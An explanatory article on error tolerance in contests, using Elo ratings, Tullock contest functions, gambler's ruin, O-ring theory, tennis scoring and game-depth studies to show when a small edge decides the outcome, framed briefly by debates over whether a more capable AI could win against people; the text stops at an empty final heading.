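# Error tolerance: when a small advantage in skill decides the outcome

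## What does it mean for a domain to forgive errors?

Error tolerance is how much and how often a competitor can err without losing. At noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a careful child can draw against any opponent, while in other contests one slip against a slightly better opponent is enough to lose. A domain is forgiving when a modest edge, meaning a difference in skill, resources or technology between two competitors, has little effect on the outcome, and sharp when such an edge nearly decides it. Chess federations, economists who study lobbying and physicists who study sports results have each adopted nearly the same formula linking the size of an edge to the chance of winning.

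Much of the recent interest in error tolerance comes from arguments about artificial intelligence. If a small edge in intelligence wins almost any contest, then an AI somewhat more capable than people could defeat them, and a company or country slightly ahead in AI might come to dominate the others. Readers had a useful debate about this in response to *When do brains beat brawn in chess* (2023), in which the pseudonymous blogger titotal describes how many extra pieces an amateur needs to beat a strong chess program.

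Some of those readers argued that even an ideal reasoner can only draw at noughts and crosses, because the game has so few positions that an ordinary player can find a good move in every one. Chess leaves more room for skill, and real life leaves far more again. They thought people handle real life about as well as a four-year-old handles a third game of chess, so even a small edge in intelligence would probably win. Others doubted that the comparison applies to real life, because people act under great uncertainty, and a genius can hardly forecast the weather a year ahead better than anyone else. They added that the only workable plans allow generously for error, and such plans tend to do about as well as similar ones. Both arguments have merit, but they concern different properties of a contest, which the formulas help to separate.

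### Ratings and expected scores

The most familiar measure of an edge in skill is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength estimated from results. It takes its name from Arpad Elo, who worked it out for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 50%. The stronger player's expected score rises to 64% with a gap of 100 points, 76% with 200, and 91% with 400. The rules of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, include a table that differs slightly from the formula at wide gaps, listing 92% for 400 points.

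An expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw, so it is higher than the chance of winning whenever draws are possible. A player with an expected score of 60% may win 60 games in every 100 and lose 40, or win 20, draw 80 and lose none. The rating gap is about 70 points in both cases, but the weaker player loses three times as often in the first, which is most of what matters to someone who only needs to avoid defeat.

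The formula does not determine this split. Ben-Moshe and Genesove make this point for chess in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), where the share of draws between evenly rated players has to be measured. Using 7.7 million tournament games, Milvang found in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2024) that this share rises from 22% at an average rating of 1800 to 40% at 2400.

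Rating each player with a single number also assumes that anyone who beats the champion will beat everyone the champion beats. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, so Elo ratings for it would be meaningless.

### Resources in place of ratings

For contests that turn on money, troops or effort, economists use a contest success function, which converts the resources of two sides into a probability of winning. The standard one comes from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, in which firms or lobbyists spend money to capture a prize such as a government favour. In the notation of Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, slightly simplified, a side with resources x facing a side with resources y wins with probability

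p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m is the steepness of the contest, which Hirshleifer called the "mass effect parameter". *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes formulas of this kind as a lottery in which each side holds tickets in proportion to its strength and a single draw picks the winner. Here strength is x^m, so m determines how many more tickets a side gets from extra resources. At m = 1, a side with 10% more resources holds 10% more tickets. At m = 20, it holds 6.7 times as many.

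| Steepness m | Chance of winning with 10% more resources | Elo gap giving the same chance | Extra resources needed to win 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 17 | 800% |
| 5 | 62% | 83 | 55% |
| 20 | 87% | 331 | 12% |
| 50 | 99% | 828 | 4.5% |

The same 10% lead is close to worthless in the top row and makes victory nearly certain in the bottom one. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Contest Functions*, explain where differences in m can come from. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and the better performance wins. With a suitable distribution of shocks, this gives Tullock's formula, and a higher m means the shocks matter less. As m falls towards zero, the contest becomes a pure lottery. As m grows without limit, the side with more resources always wins, however small its lead.

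The third column of the table is possible because Tullock's formula and Elo's are the same curve. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by x^m gives

p = 1 / (1 + (y/x)^m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(ln x − ln y)))

which is the S-shaped logistic curve, with the gap between the logarithms of the two sides' resources standing where the rating gap stood. Matching the exponents gives D = 400 · m · log10(x/y). So a ratio of resources becomes a difference in ratings, and a doubling is worth about 120 points multiplied by m.

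Hirshleifer thought that Tullock's formula was often the wrong one. He proposed making the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two sides' resources rather than their ratio. With his parameter at 0.04, 110 units against 100 win 60% of the time, and so do 1,010 against 1,000. Tullock's formula at m = 5 gives 62% and 51%. The choice matters most when one side commits nothing, because Tullock's formula then makes its defeat certain, while Hirshleifer's leaves it some chance of winning or some share of the prize. He suggested that ratios suit a uniform battlefield with full information, and that differences suit fights in which the loser has refuges and the winner tires. His case is theoretical, based on the patterns of war and surrender that each formula allows, so it does not show which one fits any particular contest.

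### Adding luck

In both formulas an overwhelming edge always wins in the end. In backgammon or poker it may not. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, therefore add a term for chance:

p = alpha/2 + (1 − alpha) / (1 + e^(−beta·s))

Here s is the gap in skill, beta is the steepness (the counterpart of m for skill), and alpha is luck, the share of outcomes decided by chance whatever the skill gap. It is as if the players toss a coin for the result with probability alpha and otherwise play a game of skill. Even an infinitely better player would lose half of the coin tosses, so nobody's chance of winning can exceed 1 − alpha/2.

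Low steepness and high luck can look the same in a small set of results. Suppose a player beats a certain rival 70% of the time in each of two games, one with no luck term and the other with alpha at 0.4. If the skill gap triples, the player's chance of winning rises to 93% in the game without luck, but only to just under 80% in the other, where 80% is the limit. So a 70% record alone cannot show how much a larger skill gap would help.

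Jerdee and Newman measure s in units of the typical spread among the competitors, so the steepness that beta measures depends partly on the game and partly on who is competing. A chess tournament restricted to masters has a low beta, although chess as a whole has many levels of skill. This matters for the comparisons they draw between sports, games and animal hierarchies.

### Margin, chance and headroom

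A domain can forgive errors for three different reasons.

A domain may have a margin within which errors don't change the result. A noughts-and-crosses player can choose a second-best square and still draw. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the contest function in which a judge compares the two performances and neither side wins if they differ by less than a threshold. In chess, the margin can be measured in rating points. Milvang estimates that when the two players' ratings average 2000, White has to outrate Black by about 96 points to win half of the games, and Black, who moves second, has to outrate White by about 150. An advantage well inside this margin mostly produces draws, and a larger one produces more wins.

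A domain can also forgive errors through chance, since the side that played worse sometimes wins. An edge in skill doesn't remove chance, though it may still be worth having on average.

The remaining possibility is a lack of headroom, the distance between the best present play and the best possible play. Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, is a clear example because it has neither draws nor dice. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated them against a program that plays those sizes perfectly. More computing power raised the ratings until the networks matched perfect play, and then the ratings stopped rising. Each step up in board width added about 500 Elo points to the distance between random and perfect play, and multiplied the computing power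 needed for perfect play by seven. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same ceiling in Connect Four, where ratings rose steadily with network size and flattened once the programs came within about 10 points of a perfect solver. When two players have both reached the ceiling, more computing power or any other resource gives neither an advantage.

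Noughts and crosses is a poor test case because it has both a wide margin and no headroom, and either could explain its draws. The readers who argued that life is sharp relied on headroom, because the world is enormously complicated and people are far from acting perfectly in it. Their critics pointed to margins, since workable plans tolerate error, and to chance, since nobody can foresee the weather a year ahead. These claims could all be true at once. Chess has far more positions than any player can master, yet its strongest players still mostly draw, so plenty of headroom does not by itself make a domain sharp.

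The argument from chance also depends on how far ahead one has to predict. One reader replied that a better forecaster would still do better on the weather two days from now. A contest of many short steps, with a chance to correct course after each, may reward skill that a single bet on the distant future would not.

### What a rating gap leaves out

Elo ratings can't directly measure how sharp a game is, because rating differences are defined by the scores they predict. FIDE calls its scale "an arbitrary one" and uses two mirrored tables to convert scores into rating differences and back. A lead of 400 points wins 91% of the available points in chess by construction, and it would do the same in any other game rated this way, such as Go or Scrabble, so the figure is not evidence that chess is sharp.

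When players' results don't match their ratings, officials can change the ratings. Between 2017 and 2019, according to a count in ChessBase's *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, players rated in the 1900s scored 86.6% in 22,150 games against players rated in the 1400s, although the rating table predicted 92%. In March 2024 FIDE raised all ratings between 1000 and 2000 towards 2000, which reduced the gaps in that range to 60% of their former size. A 500-point lead became a 300-point lead, so the stronger player's expected score fell to 85% even though neither player's skill had changed.

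Ratings can also stay the same while play improves. Ben-Moshe and Genesove studied 3.9 million games from before and after 2020, when much stronger chess software became free to everyone. The distribution of ratings hardly changed, because players' opponents were improving too. But among players with the same ratings as before, the share of games ending in draws rose by about four percentage points. The researchers estimate that a rating of 2000 after the change corresponded to about 2144 before it. In Go, where draws almost never happen, a shared improvement like this could fail to show up in the results at all.

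Even without a shift of this kind, the same gap can look large or small depending on the measure. A player who goes from winning 99% of games against an opponent to winning 99.9% has gained less than one percentage point, but has become ten times as strong when measured in lottery tickets. Fogelson and colleagues show that if two competitors both keep improving, a bounded measure such as their win rate must eventually converge, while their strength may keep diverging. Chess programs can go on getting stronger, but a program on a cheap phone already beats the world champion, so the extra strength wins almost no more games against people.

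To find out whether a domain is sharp, one has to measure how much results improve with an advantage in something else, such as time, computing power, material or money. The board-game experiments did this for computing power. In Jones's Hex experiments, a tenfold increase in training compute (the computation spent on training the program) added about 500 Elo points, which makes m roughly 1.3. Jones's rule of thumb was that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games, though the fitted slope implies closer to 70%. Neumann and Gros measured m at 0.55 in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with rotating boards, so doubling the compute in those games gives an expected score of only 59%.

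The compute needed to gain those 400 rating points therefore differs about tenfold. It takes roughly six times the opponent's compute in Hex and about 66 times in Connect Four. By the standard of the table above, all three games forgive a modest edge in training compute, even though a player with a 400-point lead scores 91% in each. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference between the games, but they point out that Jones enlarged his networks in both depth and width, while they varied only width. The value of m may therefore depend as much on how well a player turns resources into skill as on the rules of the game.

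The value of extra material depends even more on who is playing. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, put an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around the level of an international master. Kaufman, rated about 2400, expected to break even against an 1800-rated student when he started without a knight, which makes the knight worth 600 points. He guessed it was worth 50 among average eight-year-olds. He reasoned that the weaker the players are, the more likely the one who starts ahead is to blunder a piece or more and lose the advantage.

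## How does a small edge grow into a near-certain win?

A competitor who wins 51% of single rounds is about seven Elo points better than the opponent, an edge too small to notice in one round. Over many rounds, the same edge can win the contest 98% of the time. The rounds may simply add up, or they may drain each side's reserves until one side runs out. They may form a chain that a single failure breaks, or each win may make the next one easier. How sharply a small edge raises the chance of winning often depends on how the rounds fit together, so a weaker competitor who can change that arrangement can remove much of the stronger one's advantage.

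### Adding up rounds

Suppose two players play N independent rounds, and whoever wins more of them takes the match. If the stronger player wins each round with probability p, that player's lead at the end will average N(2p − 1) rounds. Luck scatters the actual lead around this average by about √N rounds. The average grows in proportion to N and the scatter only in proportion to √N, so the stronger player's prospects depend on the ratio of the two:

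z = (2p − 1) · √N

The chance of winning the match is the share of a normal curve that lies below z, the average lead divided by its standard deviation. Over 101 rounds, a player who wins 51% of rounds has an average lead of two rounds, with a standard deviation of ten. That makes z about 0.2 and the chance of winning 58%. A 98% chance needs a z of about 2.05, which takes this player roughly 10,500 rounds. A player who wins 55% of rounds needs about 420. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number, so an edge half as large needs four times as many rounds.

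Tennis nests its rounds inside one another. A player wins a game by taking at least four points and leading by two, and a set by taking six games with a lead of two. At six games all, a tie-break to seven points decides the set. Two or three sets win the match. If a player wins every point with probability p, and q = 1 − p, the chance of winning a game is

G = p⁴(1 + 4q + 10q²) + 20p³q³ · p²/(p² + q²)

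*Game, Set, Match* (Peña, Das and Wu, 2026) derives this formula and a similar one for the tie-break. The first part of this formula covers games in which the opponent wins zero, one or two points. The numbers 1, 4 and 10 count the orders in which those points can fall. The second part covers games that reach three points each, which can happen in 20 ways. A player then has to get two points ahead to win. The same kind of sum, with games in place of points and then sets in place of games, gives the rest of the table.

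| Chance of winning a point | Game | Tie-break | Set | Best of three sets | Best of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.1% | 60.6% | 63.2% |
| 55% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 81.5% | 91.0% | 95.3% |

These figures ignore the server's advantage, which is large in professional tennis. But including it changes the scoring's magnification of an edge by at most 8%, according to *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis* (Martín, Martínez and Buldú, 2026).

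A small edge grows mainly because a match has many points, and grouping them into games and sets adds very little. Martín and colleagues compared tennis, volleyball, badminton and table tennis, and found that near even play, each extra percentage point in the chance of winning a point adds about √(2N/π) percentage points to the chance of winning the match, where N is the average number of points in a match. The same formula describes a contest with no games or sets, in which the players just count points, and it was within 5% of the exact answer for all six formats they tried. A five-set tennis match between equals lasts about 272 points and a best-of-five table tennis match about 78, so a player who wins 52% of points wins 75% of the tennis matches but only 64% of the table tennis matches. A player who wins 51% of points needs 10,500 points to be nearly certain of winning, which is about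 39 five-set tennis matches.

Real results are less lopsided than the model predicts. Roger Federer won 54.1% of his points and 81.7% of his matches, while the model predicts that he would win 86% of three-set matches and 91% of five-set matches. His match record is lower because his 54% is an average over opponents of very different strength. A player who wins 50% of points against half the field and 58% against the other half also averages 54%, but wins only about 74% of three-set matches, because winning more points against opponents who already lose nearly every time adds few wins.

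Variation that affects a whole match can limit how much extra rounds help the stronger player. Suppose that player's chance per round averages 51%, but form on the day typically moves it up or down by two percentage points for the whole match. A longer match shows more reliably who is better that day, but the generally stronger player is better on only 69% of days. Playing more rounds on one day therefore can't raise their chance of winning the match above 69%. In a chess match or a war, a bad opening repertoire or a faulty plan might have a similar effect, because it hurts every round played under it.

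Nested scoring also lets a player win with fewer points than the opponent, which happened in 4.7% of the men's professional matches that Martín and colleagues studied. Fabio Fognini won 49.4% of his points and 51.2% of his matches. The model predicts that he would win 47.5% of his matches, based on the points he won in each one. He lost some sets badly, when losing extra points made no difference, and won 56.6% of the sets decided by two games or fewer. Few players manage this. A player who wins 49% of ordinary points has to win about 52.4% of the points that close a game to become the favourite while still losing most points. After allowing for chance, players differ in this ability by about one match in a hundred. Winning the points that matter most helps a slightly weaker player, but a shorter match helps much more.

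### Playing until one side runs out

Many contests have no fixed length. They go on until one side has no money, troops or patience left. Mathematicians call the simplest version gambler's ruin. Two sides hold a and b units and stake one unit on each round, and play stops when one side holds everything. If the stronger side wins each round with probability p, and r = q/p, its chance of taking everything from a starting stock of a units is

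P = (1 − r^a) / (1 − r^(a+b))

In *Gambler's Ruin*, a chapter of a textbook on mathematics for computer science, Lehman, Leighton and Meyer prove the formula with an argument that goes back to Pascal. They treat each side's units as a stack of chips with unequal values. The stronger side's bottom chip is worth r, the next r², and so on up its stack, and the values continue from the top of the opponent's stack down to its bottom chip. The two top chips are at stake in each round. The stronger side wins more often, but the chip it stands to win is worth less than the one it stands to lose, by exactly enough to make every round fair in terms of value. Its expected value at the end therefore equals its value at the start, so its chance of winning everything must be its starting share of the total value.

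With 100 units each and a 51% chance per round, the stronger side wins 98% of the time, after about 4,800 rounds on average. In a match fixed at 4,800 rounds, it would win only 92% of the time. Playing to ruin helps the stronger side more for the same average number of rounds because the contest stops early when one side is far ahead and continues while it is close.

When both sides start with n units, the formula becomes

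P = p^n / (p^n + q^n)

which is Tullock's contest formula with the chances per round in place of resources and n in place of the steepness m. So in this contest the steepness is simply the number of losses in a row that each side could absorb. Tennis players who reach three points each are in the same contest with n at 2, which is where the last fraction in the formula for a game comes from.

The weaker side can therefore make the contest more even by raising the stakes. If each round costs 10 units, the same two sides can absorb only 10 losses in a row, and the stronger one wins just 60% of the time. If they stake everything on one round, it wins 51% of the time. Norton (2022), in *The Gambler's Ruin*, analyzes American roulette, where a bet on red wins 18 times in 38. A gambler who tries to double 50 units by betting one at a time goes broke 99.5% of the time, but one who bets all 50 at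 once loses only 52.6% of the time. Norton advises anyone who must play an unfair game to make the largest bets possible.

Extra reserves help the weaker side very little. If it had 1,000 units instead of 100, it would still lose 98% of the time. Lehman and colleagues show that a roulette player who wants to win $100 with $1 bets has less than one chance in 37,000, however much money the player brings. The average loss of a few cents per bet adds up in proportion to the number of bets, while lucky swings grow only with its square root, so a player who doesn't win the $100 early will almost never win it later. The stronger side does need some reserves, because it can go broke before its small edge adds up. If it has a 51% chance of winning each round and starts with 10 units against 100, it has a one-in-three chance of winning overall. With 18 units, it is more likely than not to beat an opponent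 with any amount of reserves.

The formula assumes that neither side can leave. Suppose the weaker side, which wins 49% of rounds and holds 100 units, may stop once it is 10 units ahead. It gets there 67% of the time. It still loses about 27 units on average, because it loses 100 units if ruined and gains only 10 if it stops ahead. But a competitor that mainly wants to avoid ruin, and can leave with what it has or agree to a truce, doesn't face the near-certain defeat that the formula describes.

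### Chains that one failure breaks

In the contests so far, a lost round was only a lost round. In some projects one mistake ruins everything. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea and named it after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), a product takes n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. Leaving out capital, output is

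y = n · B · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

where B is output per worker when everyone does the job perfectly. Because the skills multiply, output rises with the nth power of skill when all the workers are equally good. If each step either succeeds or destroys the product, a hundred steps at 99% reliability succeed 37% of the time, and at 98% only 13%. A difference of one percentage point in skill thus becomes a 2.8-fold difference in output.

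Kremer used this to help explain why incomes differ so much between rich and poor countries. He cited a study of early twentieth-century textile mills in which one New England worker did as much as 2.3 German or nearly 6 Japanese workers on the same equipment. Differences that large are hard to explain by personal skill alone, but modest differences in skill could produce them if mistakes multiply. He conceded that each fact he cited might have other causes, so the evidence shows that chains could matter this much in real economies, but not how much they do.

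Higher output does not guarantee victory. If two rivals each attempt the same hundred-step project once, one with 99% reliability at each step and the other with 98%, only the better one succeeds 32% of the time and only the worse one 8%. Both succeed 5% of the time, and neither does in the remaining 55%. A long chain of steps can therefore give the better side a large relative advantage and still leave it more likely to fail than to win.

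The less skilled rival can also compensate by trying more often. In a chain of 100 steps, three independent attempts at 98% reliability per step give a 35% chance of at least one success, almost the same as the 37% for one attempt at 99%. This is consistent with Kremer's rule that numbers cannot replace quality, which applies within a single chain. He assumes that a firm can run the whole process as many times as it likes, though each run needs its own workers.

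Repairing an item takes less work than starting again. Kremer considers a version in which workers can detect a faulty item between stages and throw it away, as Rembrandt would paint the face and hands only if an assistant's work on the rest of the figure was acceptable. This saves later work, but the item is still lost. If the workers can also redo each failed step once, the chance of finishing all hundred steps rises to 99% for the better team and 96% for the worse, and the 2.8-fold gap almost disappears. An organisation that tests its work and keeps backups makes small differences in skill matter much less, without making anyone more skilful.

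Shared causes of failure make repetition less effective, but they help a project in which every step must work. If all the failures at 99% reliability came from a single cause, such as a cold morning, every step would work on 99 days out of 100, and the project would succeed 99% of the time instead of 37%.

### Is chess won by the average move or lost by the worst one?

Chess has features of both a sum and a chain, and the difference affects how much a small edge can grow. If the first serious mistake loses the game, a player who makes such mistakes half as often as the opponent wins about two-thirds of decisive games. Longer games produce fewer draws but don't raise that share. If many small losses add up to decide the game instead, a longer game favours the stronger player more, by the square-root law.

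Chess programs measure the quality of moves in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A player's average centipawn loss is how much worse their moves were, on average, than the program's preferred moves. This average alone can't explain how a small edge grows into a near-certain win. *Centipawn Loss Distribution*, a post on the chess site Lichess, points out that an average loss of 50 may come from small inaccuracies on almost every move or from one big blunder in a good game. The same loss also matters more in some positions than others. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, says that losing 100 centipawns can turn a level game into a loss but changes nothing in a game already won. *Game Intelligence* (2023) makes the same criticism of the average. Lichess therefore labels moves by how much they reduce the chance of winning, and counts a drop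 of more than 30 percentage points as a blunder.

Some chess positions are more dangerous than others. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024) defines a tipping point as a position where the gap between a good and a bad choice is larger than average, and finds that the gaps are small in the opening and grow later. In *Fragility of Chess positions*, Barthelemy (2024) measured the tension in positions from how the pieces attack and defend one another. This tension typically peaks around move 15, and the moves played after the peak can determine the result. This suggests that a few moves matter much more than the rest.

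Other evidence suggests that advantages build up. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) finds that a chess program's evaluations of won and drawn human games typically begin to separate around move 15, before the tension peaks, which suggests that players had already gained an advantage in space or piece placement. A Lichess forum thread, *perfect playing according to lichess but one player lost the game*, discusses the world champion Alexander Alekhine's win over Conel Alexander. The site found no errors by either player, not even inaccuracies, but Alekhine lost an average of 11 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move and his opponent lost 21. Over 27 moves, the difference adds up to nearly three pawns.

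Ratings don't show which of the two accounts is right, because both kinds of error decline with skill. *Hunting for Context in 336 Million Blitz Moves* found that in fast games, average loss and the chance of a major mistake both fell steadily as ratings rose. A mixture of the two accounts fits these findings best. Weak players make large errors often enough for the worst ones to decide many of their games, and as players improve, small advantages have more time to add up before someone blunders.

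### Winning that makes winning easier

When a lead helps to produce a larger lead, the edge itself grows. In the simplest case one side grows by 12% a year and the other by 10%. Starting level, the ratio between them after t years is

(1.12 / 1.10)^t

The leader is about 9% ahead after five years, but about 2.5 times as large as its rival after 50. How much that helps depends on the contest in which it spends its resources. Under Tullock's formula, a side with 2.5 times its rival's resources wins 71% of the time at a steepness of 1 and 99% of the time at a steepness of 5.

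The difference in growth rates stays constant in this example. If the lead speeds up growth, the gap can open much faster. Suppose one side starts with 51 units against 49, and the logarithm of the ratio between them grows by 10% each round. After 50 rounds, the first side has about 110 times as much as the other. Kremer describes a similar feedback in education, where people gain more from becoming skilled when their co-workers are skilled, so a small subsidy can produce large differences between countries. Battles can work similarly under Lanchester's law, since losses leave a side with less firepower to prevent further losses. The same might be true of AI systems that help build better AI systems.

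Feedback magnifies any lead, though, including one that came from luck. If whoever won the first round went on to win all the others, a stronger side with a 51% chance of winning the first round would have only a 51% chance of winning the whole contest. Strong early feedback thus keeps luck from averaging out over repeated rounds.

Followers can also catch up by copying. Suppose the leader keeps its faster growth, but the follower closes 5% of the gap each year, again measured in logarithms. The lead then levels off at about 43% and never reaches 2.5 times. If the follower closes 10% a year, the limit is about 20%. The speed of copying depends on what the lead consists of. Romer (1993), in *Idea gaps and object gaps in economic development*, distinguishes countries that lack physical things, such as factories and roads, from countries that lack the knowledge to create value in a modern economy.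 A follower has to pay for every factory it builds, but once it learns a better method it can use it everywhere, so a lead in knowledge should be easier to copy unless the leader can keep it secret.

The trailing sides may also combine. Take a leader with 40 units and two rivals with 30 each, in a contest with a steepness of 5. The leader beats either rival alone 81% of the time. If the rivals pool their resources without waste, the leader wins 12% of the time, compared with 40% at a steepness of 1. A steeper contest therefore gives the rivals a stronger reason to unite, provided they can trust each other long enough to do it.

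## How strongly do different games reward skill?

The calculations so far assumed a known chance of winning a single round, but that chance varies a lot from game to game. Backgammon players were early to look for a way to compare games. In 1980 William Robertie, a world champion, defined a "skill differential" in a trade magazine as the gap between two players at which the better one wins 70 to 75% of the time. He called the number of such gaps between the best player and the worst the game's "complexity number". Jerdee and Newman, who recount this, are among the researchers who have refined the idea into a measure called depth. Depth is the number of skill levels in a game, where players at each level beat those one level below by a fixed margin.

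### Counting levels

In *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) define a game's depth for a given set of players as the number of players in the longest possible line where each player beats the next at least 60% of the time. They offer their estimates of depth as lower bounds.

| Game | Depth (at least) |
|---|---|
| Go, full 19×19 board | 40 |
| Chess | 16 |
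| Go, 9×9 board | 14 |
| Chinese chess | 14 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 11 |
| Checkers | 8 |
| Backgammon | 4 |
| Magic: The Gathering (a card game) | 3 |
| Poker | 1 |

The order of the games looks right, but the numbers don't all seem to be based on steps of the same size. Cauwet and colleagues use a 60% step, meaning a gap in skill at which the stronger player wins 60% of games. They trace it to Robertie, but Jerdee and Newman say his step was 70 to 75%. Under the Elo formula, a 60% step is worth 70 rating points and a 70% step 147. On the small Go board, about 2,200 points separate a program that moves at random from the strongest program. That makes 31 steps of 60% or about 15 of 70%, so the 14 in the table fits the larger step. The 40 for full-size Go is based on the smaller one. It began as a count of 13 classes of player at steps of 75%. Cauwet and colleagues converted this to 35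 steps of 60%, then raised it to 40 after looking at other ratings. In steps of 70%, full-size Go would have 17 to 19 levels, and most of its lead over chess could disappear.

The length of a match also affects how strongly a game rewards skill. The online post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* points out that a match of many chess games is "deeper" than one game, because the better player is more likely to win the match than any single game. Chess with added coin flips is shallower, though all three versions involve the same knowledge and strategy. If chess had no draws, playing the best of 11 games would give it about 2.7 times as many levels of skill. The post proposes adding effort as another variable and using matches long enough to rule out luck.

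Depth also depends on which players are allowed in the line, and Cauwet and colleagues prove that depth is meaningless without some restriction on them. Suppose players can pass b bits of information to each other through their moves, for instance by where they put their opening stones in Go. One can then design 2^b players, numbered from 1. Each starts by writing its number on the board in this code, and resigns if the opponent has written a smaller one. Player 1 beats player 2 almost every time, player 2 beats player 3 almost every time, and so on. With 20 bits the line has more than a million levels, though every player in it is very bad at Go. By the same definition, a contest over who was born first is extremely deep. Depth measures how finely results rank a set of competitors, whether or not the ranking comes from skill.

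### Separating luck from depth

Robertie's count also tends to rise with the number of players, because a larger group is more likely to include both a genius and a complete beginner. Jerdee and Newman therefore count the levels between a typical pair of competitors. They define one level as the gap at which the better side wins 73% of the time. The number of levels between the typical pair is beta, the steepness in their formula, where alpha stands for luck.

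The formula was fitted to 15 sets of results from sports, human social life and animal groups. The method treats each competitor's skill as unknown and searches for the combinations of skills, alpha and beta that best explain who beat whom. In the school data, a pupil "wins" when another pupil names them as a friend and they don't name that pupil in return. In the university data, a department "wins" when another department hires one of its doctoral graduates.

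| Competition | Depth (beta) | Luck (alpha) | Chance that the better of a typical pair wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 | 0.09 | 65% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 1.01 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Online chess | 1.17 | 0.07 | 74% |
| Men's professional tennis | 1.44 | 0.04 | 80% |
| Men's international football | 1.73 | 0.04 | 84% |
| School friendships | 3.54 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Hiring by computer science departments | 4.25 | 0.01 | 98% |
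| Vervet monkeys | 6.01 | 0.07 | 96% |
| Mice | 26.48 | 0.25 | 87% |
| Hyenas | 100.58 | 0.02 | 99% |

The last column follows from the two before it. In every sport, the weaker side of a typical pair has a real chance of winning, while a low-ranking hyena almost never wins. Competition in sport is shallow, and Jerdee and Newman found little evidence of luck in it beyond the upsets that shallow competition produces.

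That result is easy to misread because luck here means only the chance of losing to an opponent no matter how bad that opponent is. Scrabble players draw their tiles at random, but a good enough player can usually overcome bad tiles, so most of that randomness shows up as low depth. The evidence for or against this narrow kind of luck is also weak. Leaving luck out of the chess fit lowers beta from 1.17 to 1.04, and the better player of a typical pair then wins 73.9% of games instead of 74.5%. The two fits differ more when the skill gap is three times as wide, at 95.8% without luck and 93.8% with it, but only about one random pairing in 370 is that uneven. For the mice, which have many lopsided contests, leaving out luck cuts beta from 26.5 to 2.1, and their hierarchy starts to look like a sport.

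Jerdee and Newman tested the model by hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them. It did at least as well as five rival methods on every data set, though in sport no method did much better than guessing. In *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons*, Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell (2025) estimated the whole curve linking skill to winning from the data. They fitted it once with smooth polynomials and once with a neural network, and the two gave similar curves for 11 data sets. The curves for animal hierarchies were almost steps, meaning that the higher-ranked animal nearly always wins, while the curves for games were much flatter.

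### Why a narrow field makes any game look shallow

Beta depends on how far apart the competitors are. If the ratings on a chess site have a standard deviation of 200 Elo points, two players picked at random typically differ by about 280 points, the better one scores 84%, and beta is about 1.6. In a tournament on the same site for a narrow band of players with a standard deviation of 50, the typical gap is about 70 points, the better player scores 60%, and beta is 0.4, even though the rules of chess are the same.

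Sport probably has low depth because its competitors are evenly matched. Jerdee and Newman suggest that organisers match them this way because nobody enjoys a foregone conclusion. Hyenas are not sorted into divisions like this. Jerdee and Newman's chess data also cover a narrow range of skill. They come from regular players on the site Lichess, with only 4.2 levels between the best and the worst, compared with at least 16 for chess as a whole in the table by Cauwet and colleagues.

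Upsets in professional leagues show the effect. In *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner examined more than 300,000 matches played up to 2005. They counted a win by the team with the worse record at the time as an upset, and a draw as half an upset.

| League | Upset frequency |
|---|---|
| English football, top division | 45.2% |
| Baseball (MLB) | 44.1% |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 41.4% |
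| Basketball (NBA) | 36.5% |
| American football (NFL) | 36.4% |

In Jerdee and Newman's results, football rewards skill more than basketball, tennis or chess. The English figure makes it look like the sport that rewards skill least, since coin tosses would give 50%. The results differ because the English figure covers clubs good enough for one division, while Jerdee and Newman used matches between national teams, some of them very weak. The treatment of draws can't explain the difference, because ignoring them changes the upset frequencies by at most two percentage points.

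The frequency of upsets also changes over time within a single sport. Ben-Naim and colleagues found that American football had become much less predictable over 40 years, while English football had become more predictable over 60. They attribute the American change to measures such as revenue sharing and the draft. A few strong teams can also be enough to make a league look skilful. Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, compared final points in 198 leagues with what equally good teams would produce by chance, allowing for home advantage. In the Spanish first division, removing three of the 20 teams was enough to make the rest of the table look random.

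The stronger the players in a field, the more their results can look like luck. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, define luck more broadly than Jerdee and Newman, so that it includes a player's own good and bad days. They estimated that such fluctuations, rather than lasting differences in skill, account for about 90% of the variation in performance in baseball, around 73% in basketball, 64% among leading chess players and 59% among professional Go players. By this measure, chess involves slightly more luck than Go at the top level, but they stress that the reverse could be true among amateurs.

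### Chess with coin flips

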